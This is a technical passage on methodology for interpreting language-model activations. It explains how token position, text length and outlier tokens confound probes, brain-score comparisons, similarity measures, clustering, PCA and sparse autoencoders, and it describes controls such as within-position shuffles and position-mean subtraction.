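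Position was the same in both classes by design, so the team balanced other possible confounds. They computed six statistics of each activation, including its norm and largest value, divided the six-dimensional space of these statistics into bins, and kept equal numbers from each class in every bin. Balancing reduced accuracy more than random removal at only two of the last ten token positions, so these statistics explain little of the probes' success. The same comparison with a random subset also works when balancing position.

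Reweighting by position is also useful outside probe studies. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the apparent specialisation of early layers in mathematics to whitespace tokens, which are more common in maths solutions than in Wikipedia articles. To rule out position as the cause, they weighted the whitespace tokens in the maths solutions to match the positions of those in the articles. They also repeated the test within each quarter of the text. The whitespace effect remained in all three models and in every quarter.

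Inspecting a probe's weights can't replace these checks. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus an effect of position, and another contains only the effect of position. The best probe gives the second coordinate a large weight because subtracting it from the first cancels the effect of position. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights pointed far from the direction in which the two classes differed, with a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

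### Testing within and across positions

Another check is to compute the AUROC separately at each position, or in narrow bins of positions if there are too few texts. A probe that uses only position will score 0.5 at every position.

The overall AUROC can hide this. In the example with 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in the second half, only 32% of the positive-negative pairs have both tokens in the same half. Suppose a probe always ranks late tokens above early ones, and has an AUROC of just 0.6 within each half. Its overall AUROC is

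$$0.64+0.32\times 0.6=0.832$$

where 0.64 is the share of pairs with a late positive and an early negative. The probe looks strong even though its ability to detect the concept is weak.

Researchers can also train a separate probe at each position, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did. Their invented names all had the same number of tokens, and the test questions in each experiment used a single template, so every position had the same role in every text. Probes distinguished between names from the first and last of six training stages with over 90% accuracy, even for names that the probes hadn't seen. Accuracy was at chance before the name began, because the activations there are identical in both classes, and a higher result would have meant a mistake in the experiment.

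Training a separate probe at each position is a slightly different test from evaluating one probe within positions, because the separate probes can each use a different direction. Their success therefore doesn't show that a single direction represents the concept throughout the text.

Training a probe on one range of positions and testing it on another is a way to check whether it relies on position. If positives tend to come later in the training data, a probe that uses position and was trained on tokens 0 to 49 may classify nearly everything from token 50 onwards as positive, which lowers its accuracy. Its AUROC might not fall, because positives may also tend to come later within the new range. The positives and negatives in the test data therefore need to be matched by position too.

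A more demanding test reverses the relationship between position and label. If 80% of positives in the training data come late in the sequence, the researcher can build a test set in which only 20% do. The position rule's AUROC then drops from 0.80 to 0.20, while a probe that detects only the concept should do about as well as before.

Poor results at new positions don't prove that a probe was using position. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes on activations from a model's reasoning to predict its next move through a grid. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over the four possible moves, so chance is 25%.

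| Trained on | Tested on sentence-final punctuation | Tested on random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-final punctuation | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| Random tokens | 51.8% | 50.9% |

The probe trained on punctuation missed information in random tokens that the other probe could detect. The model may represent its next move somewhat differently on the two sets of tokens, which would limit how well the probe generalizes but would not be a confound.

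### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing. For a probe that predicts part of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

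| Probe on ELMo activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved much of its score by memorizing words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a way to judge probe results.

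Critics have questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that predicting random labels fixed for each word is a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language, and that the best model for it is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads out properties by prompting a model. It scored about 94% on part of speech and 74% on the random tags, which made it the worst of the methods compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels, when the activations might make word identity easy to read.

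That objection matters less for a position control. The control is meant to measure how much a probe can gain from position information, so a high score is informative even if position is easy to read from the activations. How the researcher chooses the control labels matters more.

### Position controls on reasoning traces

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to position in two ways. Their probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to the right answer when copied. The study covers 25 tasks, with 9,120 questions and about two million activations per layer for each model. Copying gave the right answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It succeeded more often for activations from early in the reasoning.

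The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, while keeping the task's overall success rate. A probe can predict these labels on new questions only by decoding the position an activation came from. The within-position control, described earlier, instead shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

The team trained the real and control probes in the same way and tested them on questions left out of training. The table shows averages over the 25 tasks for one late layer of each model. Selectivity here is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, calculated from unrounded values.

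| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the better test of the confound. Its low score means that the probes could gain little from differences in success rate between positions. In the origin control, a linear probe has to learn an arbitrary label for each position, which is much harder than learning a gradual fall in the success rate. Its score could therefore be low even if the position effect were strong.

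Individual probes varied around these averages. For Llama on multistep arithmetic, the real probe scored 0.879 and the within-position control about 0.70, so position could account for a substantial part of that result. The weakest probe, Qwen's on a task about judging causes, scored 0.524, with a selectivity of -0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. Its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, so this probe gives no good evidence that the information is there. All 50 probes still had positive selectivity against the within-position control.

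Probes also worked to some extent on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Their average AUROC was 0.663 in Llama and 0.630 in Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position controls. Most of this transfer between tasks therefore doesn't come from position.

These controls count position from the start of the reasoning, so token 100 might be near the end of one trace and in the middle of another. A probe could still use the distance to the end. The control probes also reused the penalty on large weights that worked best for the real labels, which may have lowered the control scores and made selectivity look higher.

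Each question has only one activation at a given position, so comparisons at the same position are always between different questions, and the probe may partly recognise questions for which copying usually works. Checking how well the probe ranks activations from the same question would help, but those activations differ in position. Ruling out both explanations would require controlling for question and position together, as in Song and Zhong's decomposition.

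### Controlling for text length

Text length needs similar controls when a single activation or embedding represents each text. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) trained linear probes on sentence embeddings to predict how many propositions, or separate units of meaning, human annotators had marked in each sentence. Longer sentences usually contain more propositions, so they compared the probes with a simple token count.

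They trained on 5,062 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 539. The raw score is the rank correlation with the annotators' count, and the adjusted score is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of token count from the ranks. The last column gives the share of sentence pairs that each predictor put in the right order, where chance is 50%. It covers 2,341 pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions.

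| Predictor | Raw correlation | Adjusted for length | Same-length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | about 0 | not applicable |
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| CPIDR, a rule-based counter | 0.659 | -0.179 | 41.6% |

Token count beats two of the three probes on the raw correlation, but the other columns show that all three probes detect something besides length. They also show that CPIDR's apparent success comes from length. The same-length pairs are stronger evidence than the adjusted correlation, which could still contain a nonlinear effect of length.

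Length also predicts the target much better for some sentences than for others. Among sentences with at least 36 tokens, the correlation with token count fell to 0.456, compared with 0.724 for the MiniLM probe. A baseline that does well overall can therefore be weak on the texts that matter most to a study.

The team retracted the results of an earlier pilot with only 48 sentences. They had whitened the embeddings using the test sentences, then predicted each sentence from the other 47. Because there were far more coordinates than sentences, this leaked the answers. The pilot gave the older MiniLM an adjusted correlation of 0.14 and a newer model 0.58, but in the full study MiniLM did at least as well as the newer models on this measure. Controlling for length didn't prevent the leak, so researchers need both the length control and a strict separation of training and test data.

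The same tests apply directly to position for probes that read the last token. The researcher can compare texts of equal length, or check whether the probe's scores still correlate with the label after adjusting for length.

### Comparing models with brain recordings

Position has also affected studies that use a language model's activations to predict brain activity. Researchers record volunteers' brain activity while they read or listen to text, then fit a linear regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activations on the same text. The regression's accuracy on new data is the model's brain score. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues found high scores for GPT-2 XL and surprisingly good ones for untrained models. These results led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

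*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same data. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan after each sentence. Together, the number of words in the sentence and its place in the passage accounted for 98.4% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain in one experiment and 100% in the other.

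An untrained model contains information about both a sentence's place in a passage and its length. GPT-2's position vectors are random before training, but they are the same in every text, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar representations. The team summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. The first feed-forward block gives each token's activation a component with a positive average, which becomes larger in the sum as the number of tokens increases, so the sum reveals the sentence's length.

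The simple features explained less of the trained model's score. The table shows what share of the trained GPT-2 XL's explained variance each set of features accounted for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus fixed word vectors | 81% | 90% |

Fixed word vectors represent words with little or no regard for context, so most of the trained model's score doesn't depend on the more complex processing of context that people might hope to find. In another dataset, of electrode recordings from people reading eight-word sentences, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's score.

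The team gave small sets of features their own penalty in the regression, because an ordinary penalty can cause a model to underuse a few features when there are thousands of others. The same precaution is useful in conditional probing when it combines a handful of position variables with, for example, 4,096 coordinates.

They also found a serious problem with the random splits used in earlier studies of these data. These splits put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets, and scans taken close together in time resemble each other. Features that recorded only which passage a scan came from and which scans were close in time did better than GPT-2 XL, though they contained no language. With whole passages held out, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers almost reversed. This is another reason to split probe data by text.

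A follow-up by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), covers a wider range of models and methods. It reports that position and word rate do about as well as trained language models on the datasets studied, and fully account for the scores of untrained models.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agrees that the random splits were a mistake but warns against overgeneralising, because the recordings come from small groups of people and much of the material is isolated sentences or short passages. Many other studies hold out continuous stretches of text and already control for word rate. Nastase also points to larger studies that support one disputed finding, a link between how well a model predicts text and how well it predicts brain activity. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence about these datasets but much weaker evidence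 about longer, more natural stories.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares brain scores with and without positional information in the models' representations, and concludes that this information is key to the match with brain activity. But for models trained to fill in missing words, the best scores were nearly as high without positional information. The paper suggests that these models may infer position implicitly. Removing explicit position information therefore doesn't rule out position as an explanation, and a comparison with simple position features is still necessary.

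## Clustering, similarity scores and principal components

A trained probe can learn to ignore a coordinate that doesn't help its predictions. Similarity scores, k-means clustering and PCA have no labels to learn from, so large coordinates affect the result more than small ones, and a few very large ones can determine it.

### How one coordinate takes over

The cosine similarity of two activations $u$ and $v$, which runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, is a sum with one term per coordinate:

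$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Take two activations with four coordinates each:

$$u=(50,\,1,\,2,\,-1),\qquad v=(60,\,-1,\,-2,\,1)$$

The last three coordinates are exact opposites, so on their own they have a cosine of -1. But the first coordinate adds 3,000 to the inner product and the other three add -6, so the full vectors have a cosine of 0.996. The squared Euclidean distance is 124, and 100 of that comes from the first coordinate.

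If the first coordinate were 50 in both activations, the cosine would still be 0.995, but the coordinate would add nothing to the distance. A large coordinate that hardly varies therefore distorts only cosine similarity, and subtracting the average activation fixes this. If the coordinate also varies a lot, it distorts both measures, even after that subtraction.

Outlier tokens have the same effect on averages over a text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test in which the average activations of almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000. The cause was a single early token, and the study then left out position 0. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If two texts each have three tokens, the first with an activation of length 3,000 in a direction shared by both texts and the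 others with activations of length 100 in unrelated directions, the texts' average activations have a cosine of 0.998.

### Position artefacts and rogue dimensions

Researchers first noticed the problem in older models. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) ran 20,000 sentences through BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders with learned position vectors. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the activations. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 always had the highest value, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88% of cases. Unlike massive activations, these extremes occur on nearly every token.

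The same coordinates stand out in some of the models' position vectors. In BERT, only the vector for position 0 has an extreme value in coordinate 557, but LayerNorm applies the same learned scale to every token, and after the first LayerNorm the extreme value appears at every position. When the team trained RoBERTa without position vectors, the outliers disappeared. However, that model had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the version with position vectors. This weakens the evidence that position vectors cause the outliers, because a model that has barely learned its task may differ in many other ways.

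Luo and colleagues then set the outlier coordinates to zero in the saved activations. The table gives the best result over all layers for each test.

| Test | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? (cosine) | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Sentence similarity, correlation with human ratings (cosine) | 0.586 | 0.631 | 0.566 | 0.606 |
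| Sentiment of film reviews (trained classifier) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

Sentence similarity improved on all seven datasets tested. The gain on word senses is small, and the best layer and cutoff were chosen on the same data used to measure it. The trained classifier hardly changed, as expected if it had already learned to discount the outliers.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their averages are far from zero and their variance is unusually high. The paper split the cosine similarity of 500,000 random token pairs into one term per coordinate, then recomputed the cosines without the coordinates that contributed most. The last two columns give the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

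| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from one coordinate | Explained without 1 coordinate | Explained without 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT, one of the 768 coordinates almost completely determines which pairs look similar. In GPT-2, the largest coordinate mostly raises all the cosine similarities together, and the next two have more influence on the differences between pairs.

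The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to position 0. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens at position 0 have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words are. For tokens at other positions, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs to test whether the rogue dimensions were hiding information about meaning. Standardizing each coordinate worked best and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have high variance. After standardization, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The rogue dimensions therefore explain at least part of the apparent loss of general word meaning that earlier studies had found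 in the last layers.

Zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet when the edit was made in the last four layers. Zeroing massive activations in Llama-2-7B did severe damage, but the two results are compatible because the Llama edit came near the start of the network, where many later layers still depend on the activations.

### Similarity scores in newer work

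Some large coordinates have sources other than position. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* found that most of the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B's last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, and it links these dimensions to frequent words. A last-layer similarity score may therefore reflect word frequency more than position.

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing ranks. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses Spearman correlation as its main similarity measure, partly because cosine is sensitive to outliers. Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate's value with its rank among the activation's coordinates, so a value of 3,000 counts only as the highest, however far it exceeds the rest. For the two activations above, it gives 0.2 instead of 0.996. With thousands of coordinates instead of four, one outlier would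 have almost no effect.

Raw cosines also can't be compared across models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), last-token activations from different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.7 would be unusually high in the first two and slightly below average in the third. A score is more informative when reported as its difference from the average for random pairs from the same model, layer and range of positions.

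### K-means on raw activations

K-means divides activations into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance from activations to their centres.

Suppose a table contains 100 texts of 128 tokens, half about cooking and half about law. The first activation is the same in every text and lies 3,000 from the average of the others. The remaining 12,700 activations have a total variance of 10,000, which comes from three sources:

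- Position contributes 900. It moves activations steadily along one direction, from -52 at the start of a text to 52 at the end.
- Topic contributes 400. Along another direction, cooking is at -20 and law at 20.
- Everything else contributes 8,700, spread thinly over thousands of directions.

With a single cluster, the total squared distance is about 1,020 million. Giving the outliers their own cluster removes 893 million of this. All the variation among ordinary tokens adds up to only 127 million, so no division of the ordinary tokens can reduce the total by as much.

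A third cluster has to divide the ordinary tokens. Splitting every text at its midpoint lowers the variance due to position from 900 to 225, a reduction of 675 per token. Separating the half of the texts about cooking from the half about law reduces variance by only 400 per token, so k-means divides the tokens by position instead of subject.

| Table | Number of clusters | Best clusters |
|---|---|---|
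| All tokens | 2 | outliers; everything else |
| All tokens | 3 | outliers; first halves; second halves |
| Without outliers | 2 | first halves; second halves |
| Without outliers | 4 | each half of the cooking texts; each half of the law texts |
| Without outliers, position means subtracted | 2 | cooking; law |

Excluding the outliers frees the cluster they occupied, but k-means still divides the remaining activations the same way. Four clusters separate the topics, but one contains the second half of every law text, and a researcher reading those passages might mistakenly name it "legal conclusions". Only subtracting each position's mean activation makes topic the largest remaining difference.

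In a model with a weaker position effect, excluding the outliers may be enough.

### Documents cluster by topic

Song and Zhong instead computed a context component for each sequence by averaging its activations and subtracting the overall mean. All their sequences cover the same positions, so the average effect of position is the same in each, and the subtraction removes it. The table gives the average cosine similarity between context components on ordinary web text.

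| Model | Within a cluster | Between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Sequences from the same cluster are clearly more alike than sequences from different clusters in all four models, although the gap is fairly small in BERT. The clusters correspond to documents and their topics. In the team's GPT-2 illustration, each cluster contains 32 sequences from one document, so they share an author, a style and a vocabulary as well as a topic. The result shows that documents are easy to tell apart once position is removed, but it doesn't separate topic from these other properties.

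On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's similarities were 0.60 within clusters and 0.47 between them, and they varied widely from layer to layer. Outlier tokens that occur in only some sequences may be a cause, since a large value from one of them can still affect an average over 512 tokens.

### Arches and waves in principal components

A plot of the first two principal components often shows an arch. Any smooth dependence on position can produce one, whatever the texts are about.

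The simplest case is one where the similarity of two positions depends only on the distance between them. Let $p_t$ be the centred mean activation at position $t$, and suppose that

$$p_s\cdot p_t = g(|s-t|)$$

for some function $g$. PCA finds its coordinates from the eigenvectors of this table of inner products. If the positions formed a closed circle, each row of the table would be the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that the result holds approximately on an open line, away from the ends. In a text of $T$ tokens, the leading components then look roughly like

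$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t)\approx A_k\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right)$$

The first component separates the start from the end. The second has to be at right angles to it, so it separates the middle from both ends. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PC}_2}{A_2} = 2\left(\frac{\mathrm{PC}_1}{A_1}\right)^2 - 1$$

In this arch, the beginning and end of a text have similar values on PC2, so a researcher could mistakenly conclude that the model represents introductions and conclusions similarly. Higher components add more waves, and plots of three components often look like spirals.

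The argument doesn't require the distance rule to hold exactly. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarities between positions change smoothly, a few slow cosine waves are enough to rebuild them. With $k$ waves, the error is at most

$$\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m$$

where $D_m$ is the largest $m$th-order difference between neighbouring entries of the similarity table, after rescaling for text length. For $m=2$, doubling the number of waves reduces this limit to a quarter.

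A random walk, in which every step is independent of the ones before, also produces these waves. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its principal components closely matched the cosines above. For a long walk, the variance along component $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, so PC1 holds about 61% of the total. A large share for PC1 and a clean curve are therefore no evidence of a meaningful process. The essay *the purposeful drunkard*, written for interpretability researchers, applies the same warning to plots of activations from layer to layer, since each layer adds an update to a running sum.

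Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023) named these patterns phantom oscillations and showed that PCA produces them from signals that are smooth or slightly shifted in time, even if nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, add that very different datasets can have similar components, which makes it hard to tell where a component came from.

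The effect of shifts is easy to derive. Suppose every coordinate $i$ follows the same curve $z(t)$, but with its own size $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* expands this as

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

PCA can then find a second component that follows $z'(t)$, the slope of the original curve. In a language model, if many coordinates rose over a text but some rose a few tokens later than others, the second component would peak where the rise is steepest and look like a separate event in the middle of the text.

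### When the curve means something

A wave-shaped component can still reflect real structure in the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that historical years lie on an open curve in language models' representations because how often two years occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries, including the circle of months and a sphere for objects in the night sky. In these cases, the shape shows that neighbouring items have similar statistics, but not that the model computes with waves.

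Two studies of other neural networks checked for phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists their usual signs, which are that each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. In a network trained on nuclear physics data, the leading components also separated even from odd numbers of protons, which a smooth curve would not do. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to small transformers during training, and relied on the curve's overall trend only because a separate measure of performance agreed with it.

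Neither study tests token positions in a language model. The closest test is Song and Zhong's experiment with random tokens, in which the smooth curve still appeared without meaningful text.

### Shuffling within positions

The within-position shuffle used for nonlinear probes can also test whether position alone produces a pattern in these analyses. Shuffling the activations at each position among texts keeps each position's mean, but the shuffled texts no longer have a consistent topic.

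Shuffling works for results that depend on which text an activation came from, such as averages over a text or paths through it. If the similarity of 0.44 within GPT-2's clusters comes from the documents, shuffling should lower it to about the level between clusters. If it stayed at 0.44, position would be enough to explain it.

The same shuffle is useless for PCA or k-means on individual tokens, because the table still contains the same rows. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) points out that shuffling the words of a text doesn't change the covariances or principal components. An arch would remain after the shuffle whether or not it had anything to do with position.

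For these methods, the researcher should shuffle each coordinate separately within each position. This keeps the position means and each coordinate's spread but breaks the links between coordinates that a topic or concept creates. If a component keeps its shape and most of its variance after the shuffle, position is enough to explain it. A concept that lies along a single coordinate would also survive the shuffle, so it helps to apply a random rotation to all the activations first, which spreads the concept over many coordinates. Outliers should be removed before the rotation.

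In the cooking and law example, this shuffle would preserve the division into first and second halves but not the division by topic that appears after subtracting the position means.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a similarly strict control to test whether activations reflect a tree of concepts. It keeps the same vectors in each sampled tree and shuffles only their places in it. The real trees matched the predicted geometry better than the shuffled ones did, so the result depends on which vector belongs to which concept.

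### Low-entropy middle layers

Outliers also affect estimates of how many directions a layer uses. A common measure is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the activations' total squared length along the $j$th strongest direction. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ is an effective number of directions. In many models the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

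Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace this drop to the length of the BOS activation. They compared six models on 7,500 maths problems, and found an average correlation of -0.9 between the changes in BOS length and in entropy from one layer to the next. If the strongest direction holds at least a share $p$ of the squared length, their bound on the entropy is

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

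where $r$ is the number of directions available. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the first one puts 99% of the squared length along its own direction. Even if the other 127 tokens are spread evenly over 127 directions, the entropy is 0.10 and the effective number of directions is 1.1. Without the first token it would be 127.

The team interprets the valley as a stage in which the model compresses information, and suggests that this helps with tasks such as classification. Their linear probes did best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, where the entropy is low. But an outlier can lower the entropy of the whole table without any change in the other tokens, so the valley alone is poor evidence that the model compresses information. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 explains only 3% of the variance once position 0 is removed, which suggests that ordinary tokens still use many directions.

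The absolute length of the first activation can be misleading here. In Gemma 7B, the BOS activation is long from the start, and the difference in length appears because the other activations become shorter. The ratio of its length to theirs is therefore a better measure.

The first token can also affect the choice of layer. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) takes its features from layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, partly because the first token's activation surges at layer 11 and the effective number of directions collapses. Other reasons include numerical stability, but the collapse alone wouldn't make layer 11 worse for an analysis that leaves out the first token.

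Dimension estimates based on nearest neighbours are less sensitive to outliers, because each activation counts once regardless of its norm. If one token in 128 is an outlier, it contributes less than 1% of the measurements.

Comparisons between layers or models can go wrong in the opposite direction, by making unrelated activations look alike. A popular measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). For two centred tables $X$ and $Y$ with the same tokens in their rows, it is

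$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the same tokens are outliers in both tables, and this shared pattern holds a share $w$ of the variance in each. If the rest is spread evenly over $n$ directions and is completely unrelated between the tables, then

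$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2/n}$$

With $w$ at 50% and $n$ at 100, this is 0.99, although half the variance in each table has no counterpart in the other.

A gradual effect of position can do the same. If it accounts for 10% of the variance in both tables and follows the same pattern in each, and the other 90% is spread over 1,000 unrelated directions, CKA is 0.93. Excluding outliers would not change this score, so both tables need their position means subtracted before they are compared.

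## Training and evaluating sparse autoencoders

Like clustering and PCA, SAEs don't use labels. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever contributes most to the activations, and position contributes to every token's activation. Some latents therefore represent position. Outlier tokens can also distort the scores that researchers use to choose latents and compare dictionaries.

### Position latents in GPT-2

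*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes three position latents that kept appearing in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, even when the SAEs differed in size and training method. They were always the three latents active on the most tokens.

| What raises the latent's activation | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| A later position | about 40% |
| An earlier position, except the first | about 35% |
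| Being the first token | about 30% |

The first-token latent usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens. But each text had 64 tokens, so nearly all of the 30% of tokens on which the latent is active are later ones, where its values are much smaller and follow no clear pattern. The team suspects that the model's activations on these later tokens just happen to lie slightly along the first-token direction. A researcher could identify this latent correctly by reading only its strongest examples, but would see mostly noise in a sample of all its active tokens.

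These SAEs received activations rescaled to unit length, so rescaling doesn't prevent a first-token latent.

Position latents are easiest to study at the input to GPT-2's first layer, where each activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Researchers can run an SAE on every combination of the two and see exactly what each latent responds to. In one SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on 128-token texts, about 50 latents depend mainly on position. Each responds to a range of neighbouring positions. Neighbouring position vectors are so similar that a separate latent for each position would add little.

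This SAE fails on longer texts. Latents for early positions activate again far beyond token 128, and the reconstruction error exceeds that of a random vector of similar length. Latents for particular tokens also activate on the wrong ones. For example, one that should respond to arrows such as "->" activates on the word piece "leep". SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, don't seem to have this problem, but it is still safest to test an SAE before applying it to texts longer than those in its training data.

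### Distance from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, searched for position latents in Gemma 2 2B. They examined the dense latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. For each one, they projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's direction. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this projection and three distances:

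- from the start of the text
- from the last line break, as a stand-in for the start of the paragraph
- from the last full stop, as a stand-in for the start of the sentence.

A latent counted as a position latent if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent in layer 5 was unaffected by extra line breaks that the team added only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs. Full stops and line breaks often occur together, which makes sentence and paragraph latents hard to tell apart.

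The rank correlation test can miss some position latents. It detects a steady rise or fall in activation across positions, but a latent active only in the middle of each text would score about zero. A plot of each latent's average activation by position would show both patterns.

### Artefacts or real features?

Researchers disagree about whether dense latents reflect the model or the SAE's training. In GPT-2, the first-token latent is always paired with a latent that points in almost exactly the opposite direction and has no clear meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that such pairs are optimization failures, in which one latent cancels the other's spurious activity.

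Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens form similar pairs, but interpret them differently. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Distance from the start of a text could be one such quantity, and it is relevant on every token.

To test whether training alone produces dense latents, the team trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They set this part of the activations to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest, which had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect, and the results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations.

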